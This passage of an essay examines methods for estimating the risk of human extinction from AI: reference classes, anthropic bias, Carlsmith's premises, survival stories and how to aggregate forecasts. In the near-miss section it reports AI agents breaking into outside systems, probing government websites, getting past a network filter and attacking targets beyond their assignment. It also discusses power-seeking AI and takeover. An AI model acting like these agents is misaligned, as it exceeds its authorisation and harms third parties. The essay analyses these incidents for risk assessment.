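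### What each class leaves out

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual rate of one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, they would have had a one in ten chance, so the true rate is probably below that too. These limits are equivalent to extinction risks of about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

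The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude new technologies and illustrate why with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest limit. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but almost no evidence about the risk from AI.

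A related class is other proposed threats to humanity's survival that someone has quantified, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. The argument for using it is that killing everyone is hard, whatever the cause. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably gives too low a figure for AI, because an AI system with a goal might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid.

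People who are worried about AI more often compare it with the arrival of humans. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans reached them. But the extinction rate depends on which intelligent species we include. If only humans caused extinctions, the average is about 6% across the eight living species of great ape and 0.1% across the 450 or so species of primate. The rate also depends on which animals we count as victims. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* puts the number of vertebrate species lost since 1900 at about 543, less than 2% of the 29,400 species it evaluated.

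This class leaves out that people design AI and can test it, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. That would make the figures too high. They could also be too low, because AI might surpass people by more than people surpass other animals. The extinctions also took thousands of years, so at a human pace AI would cause almost none in its first 50 years. But if the pace depends on how much computation a newcomer has done, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI could fit that whole history into 50 years. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

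Industrial accidents and faulty products are much better documented, but using them as a base rate requires deciding how serious a failure must be to count. Manufacturers eventually recall about 58% of American car models, while the chance that a defect in a particular component kills the car's owner is around three in a billion. Freitas-Groff includes both in his class of product defects. These failures are also not much like an AI system that copies itself or resists being switched off, because a defective car can't make other cars defective and an explosion at a chemical plant ends when the chemicals run out.

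Sceptics sometimes point to earlier predictions of doom, all of which have failed. If there were 200 of them, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 0.5% chance of coming true. This calculation treats a preacher who worked out a date from scripture and an engineer worried about her own invention as equally reliable. A list of specialists' warnings about their own fields would be much shorter, so the rule would give a higher figure. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

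### Whether survival distorts the record

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors will underestimate lethal dangers because they can only look back on histories that people survived. In its example, there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Historians on the 550 planets with survivors would therefore find an eruption in the past of only 50, or about 9%, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no historian would find one, however common they were.

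Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how much this could distort their limits. They supposed that early humans had to develop something, such as language or writing, before they could study their past. If this depended on a single chance event, the limits would rise by less than a factor of two, even if the event usually took billions of years. This is because, on a very dangerous planet, only a species that developed quickly would live long enough to study its past. If species there typically lasted 1,000 years, those that survived to study their past would find a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

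The distortion is severe only if the development takes almost exactly the same long time everywhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, since some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also compared their limits with extinction rates from the fossil records of other mammals, whose survival has little to do with whether humans are here to study them. Those rates were well below the limits.

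Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no distortion to correct. He imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would survive its destruction. Suppose nine in ten eruptions kill everyone on Earth, and the Martian thinks the chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. If no eruption happens, she should become 64% confident that the chance was 10%, because the probability of no eruption was 90% in that case and 50% in the other. Thomas thinks people on Earth should reach the same conclusion because they have the same evidence about eruptions.

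The earlier argument takes survival for granted. Among survivors, 91% would find no eruption in their past if the chance of one was 50%, and 99% would if it was 10%, so finding none seems to show very little. But survival is also evidence, since its probability was 55% if the chance of an eruption was 50%, and 91% if it was 10%. Someone who takes both facts into account arrives at a 64% probability that the chance was 10%, as the Martian does. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject one of his premises, about how people should reason about their own existence.

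For AI, this dispute matters less than the choice of reference class. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a distortion of at most a factor of two in their simplest model, whereas switching from ten technologies to 3,000 centuries changes the estimate by a factor of 250. The distortion is also much weaker for catastrophes that leave many survivors to record them, such as one in which AI killed a tenth of humanity.

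### Combining classes that disagree

Freitas-Groff calculated the following figures for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. For each class, he averaged the results of several ways of counting, giving less weight to those he found redundant or implausible.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
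| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |

To combine the classes, he gave the most weight to displaced species, followed by known threats of extinction. The ordinary weighted mean was 3.75%. He also calculated a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root, and got 0.03%. The two means summarise the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100, because an ordinary mean depends mostly on the highest figures, while very small figures pull a geometric mean down sharply. For two classes that give 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

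Freitas-Groff concludes that the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 is between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined. He also used past cases to estimate the share of resources now available to humans that AI would control, and the averages for that were much higher, at 16–26%. Someone who regards a loss of control as the catastrophe would therefore start from a much higher number.

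One objection to estimating risk from reference classes is that it turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates across them shows roughly what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows what someone has to believe to reach an extreme estimate. Nearly all the high figures for extinction that he takes seriously come from displaced species, so a person who expects extinction should be able to explain why AI is more like the arrival of humans than like earlier inventions. He treats the results as a starting point that people should adjust.

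In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that the problem is worse for some events than for others. They borrow Tetlock's example of forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Tetlock considers such events about as unusual as forecasting can handle. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual, so they would take only qualitative insights from past catastrophes.

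The defence works better against extreme estimates than for choosing between moderate ones. It gives people a reason to question Yampolskiy's 99.99%, which is well above the highest figure in the table. But the spread covers only the comparisons that one person thought of, so the truth could lie outside it, and it doesn't set a limit like the one on the natural extinction rate. Even if AI did belong with the ten categories of threatening inventions, their clean record would be fairly weak evidence, because such a record has less than a 1% chance of occurring only if the true rate is above 37%.

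Freitas-Groff's range could still settle some decisions, because even its lowest figure, one in 10,000, is 40 times the probability needed to justify the cost of the £10 billion rule discussed earlier.

### Whether near misses help

Nuclear regulators also have too few major accidents to estimate a rate from, so the NRC studies malfunctions that could have led to one, which it calls precursors. If a reactor's main cooling pump fails and the backup works, for example, analysts use a model of the plant, of the kind that the *Reactor Safety Study* pioneered, to calculate the chance that the backup and the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years passed without a core melt but included 20 malfunctions that each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing one, and another malfunction with a one in 20 chance. The expected number of melts would be 0.07, or about one per 14,000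 reactor-years.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents that might serve as precursors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Also in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, and the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training. These add up to seven incidents if the probing of government websites counts as one.

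Even this count depends on whether we count victims or agents. Hugging Face was one victim, but outside investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Laplace's rule also gives an absurd result when applied to the incidents, because it doesn't account for what the agents did or how far they were from causing mass deaths. None of the seven incidents caused a catastrophe, so the rule gives a one-in-nine chance that the next one will, and a 47% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next seven.

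To turn the incidents into a rate, we would need to know how many times agents had run in similar conditions. Seven incidents in 10,000 runs would be alarming, while seven in ten billion would suggest that agents nearly always stay within their limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could calculate a rate for a simulation because it knew the number of runs. The Next Web reported in September that an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These rates let us compare the two models, but they don't show how often either would do this in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

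A base rate would also require complete reporting. American reactor operators have to report certain malfunctions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but AI developers mostly decide what to publish. They also can report only what they notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. If the number of reported incidents doubles next year, agents may have become more dangerous, or developers may have become better at noticing incidents.

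Linking small incidents to large ones is the hardest step. Freitas-Groff tried to do this with a database of harm from AI systems, by fitting curves to the number of people affected and extending them to eight billion deaths. The estimated annual chance of that many deaths ranged from zero to about one in 10,000, depending on the curve and on which harms he counted. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he calls the results very tenuous.

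More data would not necessarily solve this. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack fell steadily as the number of deaths rose. Extending that trend to the death of all humans gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. But the attacks in the data span only three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. The exponent that describes how quickly the chance falls also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Deaths caused by AI are much rarer than deaths from terrorism, and titotal adds that data on them would describe today's systems, whereas people worry about future ones.

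The incidents can still change an estimate by showing that one part of it was wrong. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that AI agents would ever break into outside systems without permission, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if they did. If she saw no other route to catastrophe, her total was 0.2%. Now that agents have done this, the 10% becomes 100% and her total rises to 2%. But the developers also contained the disclosed incidents before anything like a catastrophe happened. If that persuades her to halve the 2%, her new estimate is 1%, five times her original 0.2%.

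## Whether breaking the risk into steps removes framing or adds it

The forecaster who raised her estimate from 0.2% to 1% knew which number to change because she had split the risk into two steps. Splitting might also protect her from wording effects, since it is easier to think clearly about whether AI agents will break into outside systems than about the end of humanity. But if choosing different steps would have led her to a different total, she has only replaced one framing with another.

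### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it no longer controls. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and can work out what they would gain from power over people. He splits the risk into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

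The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports their medians, shown here beside his own figures:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
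| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. An increase of that size doesn't require a large change to any one premise. Raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% would have doubled the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central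 estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The steps do show where the superforecasters disagree with him. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with his 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The widest gap is over whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a loss of power for nearly everyone. Studying how well society contains serious failures would therefore do more to settle this dispute than arguing about when advanced AI will arrive.

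Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, unlike the others, as largely a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for it, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5% without any change in what they expected to happen.

Other reviewers of Carlsmith's argument disagreed even more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, and Nate Soares's was over 77%.

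The superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. A gap like this can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each judge two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%. Multiplying a group's median answers may therefore give a total that hardly anyone in the group believes.

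### Whether long chains push estimates down

Such gaps may also come from errors in how people estimate each step. Carlsmith warns that his result may depend on the number of premises, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise can't put a six-premise argument above 53%, or a twelve-premise argument above 28%, even if she would be nearly certain of every step after thinking it through. People may also fail to take the earlier premises as true when they estimate the next one. A great deal has gone wrong by the time AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, so a forecaster who still pictures today's world will underestimate the probability of the next step. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this group of errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

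Carlsmith replies that a forecaster who skips the steps can make the opposite mistake and overlook how many things have to happen. Some conclusions do need many premises, and for those a low overall probability is correct.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) provides a rough test. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a series of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. He also asked them directly how likely it was that out-of-control artificial general intelligence would cause a catastrophe if someone invented it. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps therefore gave estimates about a fifth to a quarter lower than asking directly. This difference is small compared with the disagreement among Carlsmith's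 reviewers, but the same people answered both kinds of question, and the difference might have been larger between separate groups.

The same survey supports the diagnosis drawn from the superforecasters' answers. The self-described experts and the full group gave similar figures for most steps, but the experts put the chance that a dangerous AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone at 76%, and the full group put it at 57%.

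Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect of long chains by rewriting his argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also reversed both versions to argue that humanity would be fine, and got about 95%. But he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones, and he was by then used to thinking in six premises, so we can't tell what he would have said if he had started with three.

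Some critics object more to the direction of the argument than to its length. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland complains that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who assumes that all will be well unless six things go wrong is likely to give a low estimate of the risk, but she might give a much higher one if she began by asking what has to go right.

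### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from what has to go right and lists four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals would.

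Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of avoiding destruction fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier ways have already failed. If each way has a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6.25%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics, who usually criticise other people's stories of destruction, to say which story of survival they believe and defend it. Someone who relies on a ban, for example, has to explain how it would last for thousands of years when every country could gain by breaking it. They argue that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident in these stories. But the confidence needed in each story depends on how many stories are listed. To bring the risk below 1%,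 each of four stories needs about a 68% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. With six stories, about 54% is enough.

Their 66% is not directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. They consider the next few thousand years, not the period to 2070, and their definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They also chose their numbers to illustrate the method.

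The arithmetic of the two methods is nevertheless the same, because each way to survive is the failure of one step towards destruction. "A ban works" is the opposite of "nobody stops the research". Take the example in which each way has a 10% chance. Humanity survives if the first way works, or if the first fails and the second works, and so on:

10% + 0.9 × 10% + 0.9² × 10% + 0.9³ × 10% = 34.4%.

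The chance of destruction was 65.6% and the chance of avoiding it was 34.4%, which add up to 100%. Someone whose conditional probabilities are consistent will get the same answer whichever way she runs the argument.

This remains true when the argument branches. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes out both the good and the bad outcomes from one set of four probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that someone builds transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. A takeover ends well only if the AI is both well aligned with human interests and corrigible, meaning open to correction. If p₃ is the chance that it fails one of these conditions and p₄ the chance that it fails the other after meeting the first, then

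p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four steps is given 50%, the probability of doom is 18.75%. It would be 6.25% if doom required all four. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that either of the last two failures is enough, so a reader should check how the steps are connected before looking at the numbers.

### A gap as a test

Real people's answers may well imply different risks depending on whether they are asked about failures or safeguards. Imagine someone who says 40% whenever a question describes a specific development that sounds possible but not likely. If an interviewer asks her about four things going wrong, her answers imply a 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, chance of destruction. If the interviewer asks about the four matching safeguards, she gives each a 40% chance of working and therefore a 60% chance of failing, which implies a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of destruction.

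Breaking the risk into steps also lets her see which answers to reconsider. She gave a ban a 40% chance of failing and a 40% chance of working, which leaves 20% unaccounted for, and she can make the same comparison for each of the other steps. If she had instead directly estimated a 5% chance of doom and a 90% chance of survival, she would know only that 5% was missing.

Dung, a philosopher who replied to the survival stories paper, proposes a related test for lists that may be incomplete. An argument for destruction, like a risk model with few scenarios, tends to underestimate the probability of destruction. A list of ways to survive probably omits some, so it tends to overestimate that probability. He suggests treating the two estimates as a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

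This test will miss most errors. A lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 66% pass easily, and so would almost any pair of figures from a pessimistic list of ways to survive and an optimistic argument for destruction. If Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise should have been 5%, his total could be too high to be a lower bound, despite the routes he left out. The test would be stricter if both lists covered the same events over the same period, because then any gap would need explaining.

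Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none under human control, that prevent one another from taking over. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth way to survive. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the 66% risk estimate would fall to 52%.

They agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare themselves to a host who lists the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list isn't complete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because the host can draw on experience of many missed parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman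 AI.

### What people overlook in a list

People overlook missing items even on familiar subjects. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those branches a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the 39% went to the causes still shown, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

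This is a reason to doubt the host's confidence. Readers who see four ways to survive will tend to underrate a fifth, just as readers who see only Carlsmith's route to catastrophe will tend to underrate other routes. Adding an "other" entry isn't enough to prevent this, since the people in the experiment had one.

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with what they called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

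s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of an event brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose people give "catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, and so put the risk at 10%. If an interviewer replaces "catastrophe" with "misuse" and "loss of control", each with a support of 0.8, their estimate rises to 1.6/10.6, or 15%. If she instead divides "no catastrophe" into several ways to survive, with a total support of 12, their estimate falls to 1/13, or 8%.

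Breaking a risk into parts can raise or lower the estimate. The total tends to rise when the parts are alternatives, any of which is enough to cause the catastrophe, and to fall when they are steps that must all happen. SaferAI's cyber models list several attacks and split each one into steps, so they have both effects, and there is no reason to expect these to cancel out. A modeller could measure the net effect by giving different breakdowns of the same risk to randomly chosen groups of experts. If the groups' totals were far apart, she would know that her choice of breakdown accounted for much of the result, but she still wouldn't know which breakdown to believe.

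### How to average uncertain steps

When people disagree about every step by large factors, someone also has to choose how to average their totals. In an essay for the Future Fund's competition, Bates showed how much this choice matters. He simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking one of his 42 respondents' answers at random for each step and multiplying the answers together.

About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while around one in twenty was 50% or higher. The results skew low because high answers on other steps can't make up for a low answer on one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the total stays there even if the sixth step is certain. The ordinary mean of the forecasts was around 15%, the same as the Future Fund's estimate. Bates used the geometric mean, 1.6%, as his headline figure.

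Critics disputed the use of the geometric mean, and an example with two values shows why. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%. The ordinary mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.0002), or about 0.6%. The corresponding chances of survival are 80% and 99.98%. Their ordinary mean is about 90%, which matches the 10% chance of catastrophe, but their geometric mean is 89.4%, which implies a 10.6% chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean therefore gives a risk of 0.6% or 10.6% depending on whether one averages the chances of catastrophe or of survival, which is the kind of framing effect that the steps were supposed to remove.

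Averaging odds instead of probabilities partly fixes the problem. The odds of catastrophe in the example are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 5,000, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. This result is the same whether the question asks about catastrophe or its absence, but it is still much lower than the ordinary mean. Some people defend this method for combining different forecasters' opinions because it gives someone who is very sure of safety as much influence as someone who is very sure of disaster.

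That defence doesn't fit Bates's interpretation of his results. He writes that we may live in a low-risk world or a high-risk one, and that his simulation shows how likely each is. If so, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, the average of the risk in each world weighted by how likely that world is. His simulation then supports the Future Fund's 15%. Bates concedes that people could argue about whether 1.6% is the right figure for a bet, and says he cares more about the spread than about any single number. The spread matters in practice because, if most of the danger lies in a small share of possible worlds, it is worth spending a lot to find out whether ours is one of them, as he recommends.

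Bates also admits that his method breaks down if the steps are correlated. SaferAI takes each simulated run from a single expert, but Bates's computer mixes different people's answers. Suppose one respondent says 90% for all six steps and another says 10%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 53% and one in a million, with an ordinary mean of about 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 1.6%. (Bates got the same figure by a different route, but this is a coincidence.) The geometric mean is 0.07% in both cases, because it doesn't depend on whose answers go together. It is therefore more stable, but it doesn't reflect the correlation between each person's answers, which here changes the ordinary mean by a factor of 17.

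Bates checked whether the number of steps mattered by merging six steps into four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. But he reused the answers he already had, so his check can't show whether people would have answered differently if asked only four questions, which is the effect that worried Carlsmith.

### Scenarios with dates

A story about how AI might end in disaster is also a chain of steps, usually a very long one without any numbers. If a scenario has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Yet readers often find a story more likely when it has more details. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. Other forecasters were asked how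 likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, and their average answer was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the story less probable, but it also made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and the AI researchers who gave a higher probability to a catastrophe when the question named its cause may have made it too.

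*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that scenarios can be more detailed than the evidence justifies. It calls for separate evidence for each step and advises against presenting scenarios as forecasts. But a low probability for one scenario doesn't show that the danger it illustrates is small. Thousands of other scenarios might lead to the same outcome, and their combined probability could be high even if each one is unlikely.

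Details with dates are useful because people can check them. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI development in stages from 2025 to late 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, an American company races ahead and its AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, what takes two years in the scenario would take just over three. The project was grading its own work, but it had put the predictions in writing beforehand, so others can check the grade.

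The grade is not evidence for one ending over the other, because the predictions for 2025 are the same in both. A reader who was impressed by those predictions has equal reason to take each ending more seriously.

The grade could still change her estimate of the total risk. Suppose she had thought there was a 20% chance that AI would advance about as fast as in the scenario, with a 30% risk of extinction if it did and a 1% risk if it didn't. Her total was 6.8%. If the grade persuades her that the chance of such fast progress is 40%, her total rises to 12.6%. The entire increase comes from her new estimate of the chance of fast progress. Her 30% figure is still untested, and it contributes most of the new total.

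Predictions about whether AI systems deceive their developers, and whether the developers notice, would bear more directly on that 30%. *AI 2027* contains some, but the most important come in the second half of 2027, shortly before the story splits. If events follow the scenario, we will learn which ending was right very soon after grading those predictions.

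## Who is independent enough to check an estimate

Anyone can repeat the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, but a 5% estimate of the chance of extinction can't be graded that way. People deciding whether to believe such an estimate tend to ask whether others give a similar figure. Agreement is reassuring only if those others might have given a different one.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

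When n experts' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average, as before, has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so m is the number of independent experts that the group is worth. If 100 experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, m is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more of them hardly helps:

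| Experts | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that dependence can greatly affect precision.

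Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps more. If the 100 experts come equally from two professions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each profession and 0.1 between them, they are equivalent to 3.3 independent experts instead of two.

Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of extinction, because that would require knowing the errors. The spread of the answers is a poor substitute, since an error that everyone shares doesn't affect the differences between answers. If a statistician treated 100 answers as independent when their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and used their spread to calculate a margin of error for the average, that margin would be about a tenth of what it should be.

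Forecasters who disagree widely can still share a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' nonzero estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 spanned a factor of 100 billion. Those estimates could all have been too high, or all too low, for the same reason.

Groups can also share errors. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, but both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. The average of their forecasts is less accurate than the superforecasters' forecast alone.

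People also revise their estimates after hearing other people's. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes lowering his estimate of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% because of the tournament's results. He also considers acting on the experts' view while keeping his own estimate unchanged, so that nobody who consults him counts the experts twice. A reader who gives equal weight to a blogger's 33% and a tournament's 3% arrives at 18%. But if the blogger has already moved halfway towards the tournament and published 18%, she arrives at 10.5%, unknowingly giving the tournament three-quarters of the weight.

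### Who ends up in the sample

According to FRI's report on the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. This is unsurprising, because FRI had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

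The difference in meetup attendance could greatly change the groups' mean estimates without changing their medians. Suppose everyone who had been to a meetup said 10% and everyone else said 1%, whatever they knew about AI. The experts' mean would be 4.8% and the superforecasters' 1.8%, but both medians would be 1% because attendees were a minority of each group. The published gap is between medians, so attendance could explain it only by affecting estimates in a more complicated way than this. The 42% attendance figure for experts also covers every field, and the share among AI experts may have been different.

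We also don't know that the meetups made anyone more worried. Someone might become worried after reading the arguments on her own, and only then look for people who agree with her. Her estimate would then be as independent as anyone else's, even though someone counting meetups would treat it as part of a bloc.

The participants also read the same FRI background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. If the list pulled people towards 5%, the superforecasters mostly resisted it, since their median was far lower. But it may have led the most worried participants to give lower estimates than they otherwise would have. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest figures on the list, around 10%, as the most alarming answer they could respectably give.

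Accounts differ on how much expertise the tournament's experts had. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he met. FRI says its sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Both accounts could be accurate, because McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

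AI Impacts avoids some of these problems by inviting published AI researchers whatever their views on risk, but only 17% of them responded in 2022. If a fifth of the field was worried about extinction, and 30% of the worried researchers responded but only about 14% of the others, worried researchers would have made up 35% of the respondents.

The bias could also run the other way, if the most worried people are too busy to fill in surveys. With a response rate of 17%, when half of the respondents give a risk of at least 10%, they make up 8.5% of everyone invited. Without some assumption about who declines, the true share of invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%. AI Impacts could narrow this range by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and offering them much more money to respond. If their answers resembled the original ones, non-response would be much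 less of a concern.

### Interests on every side

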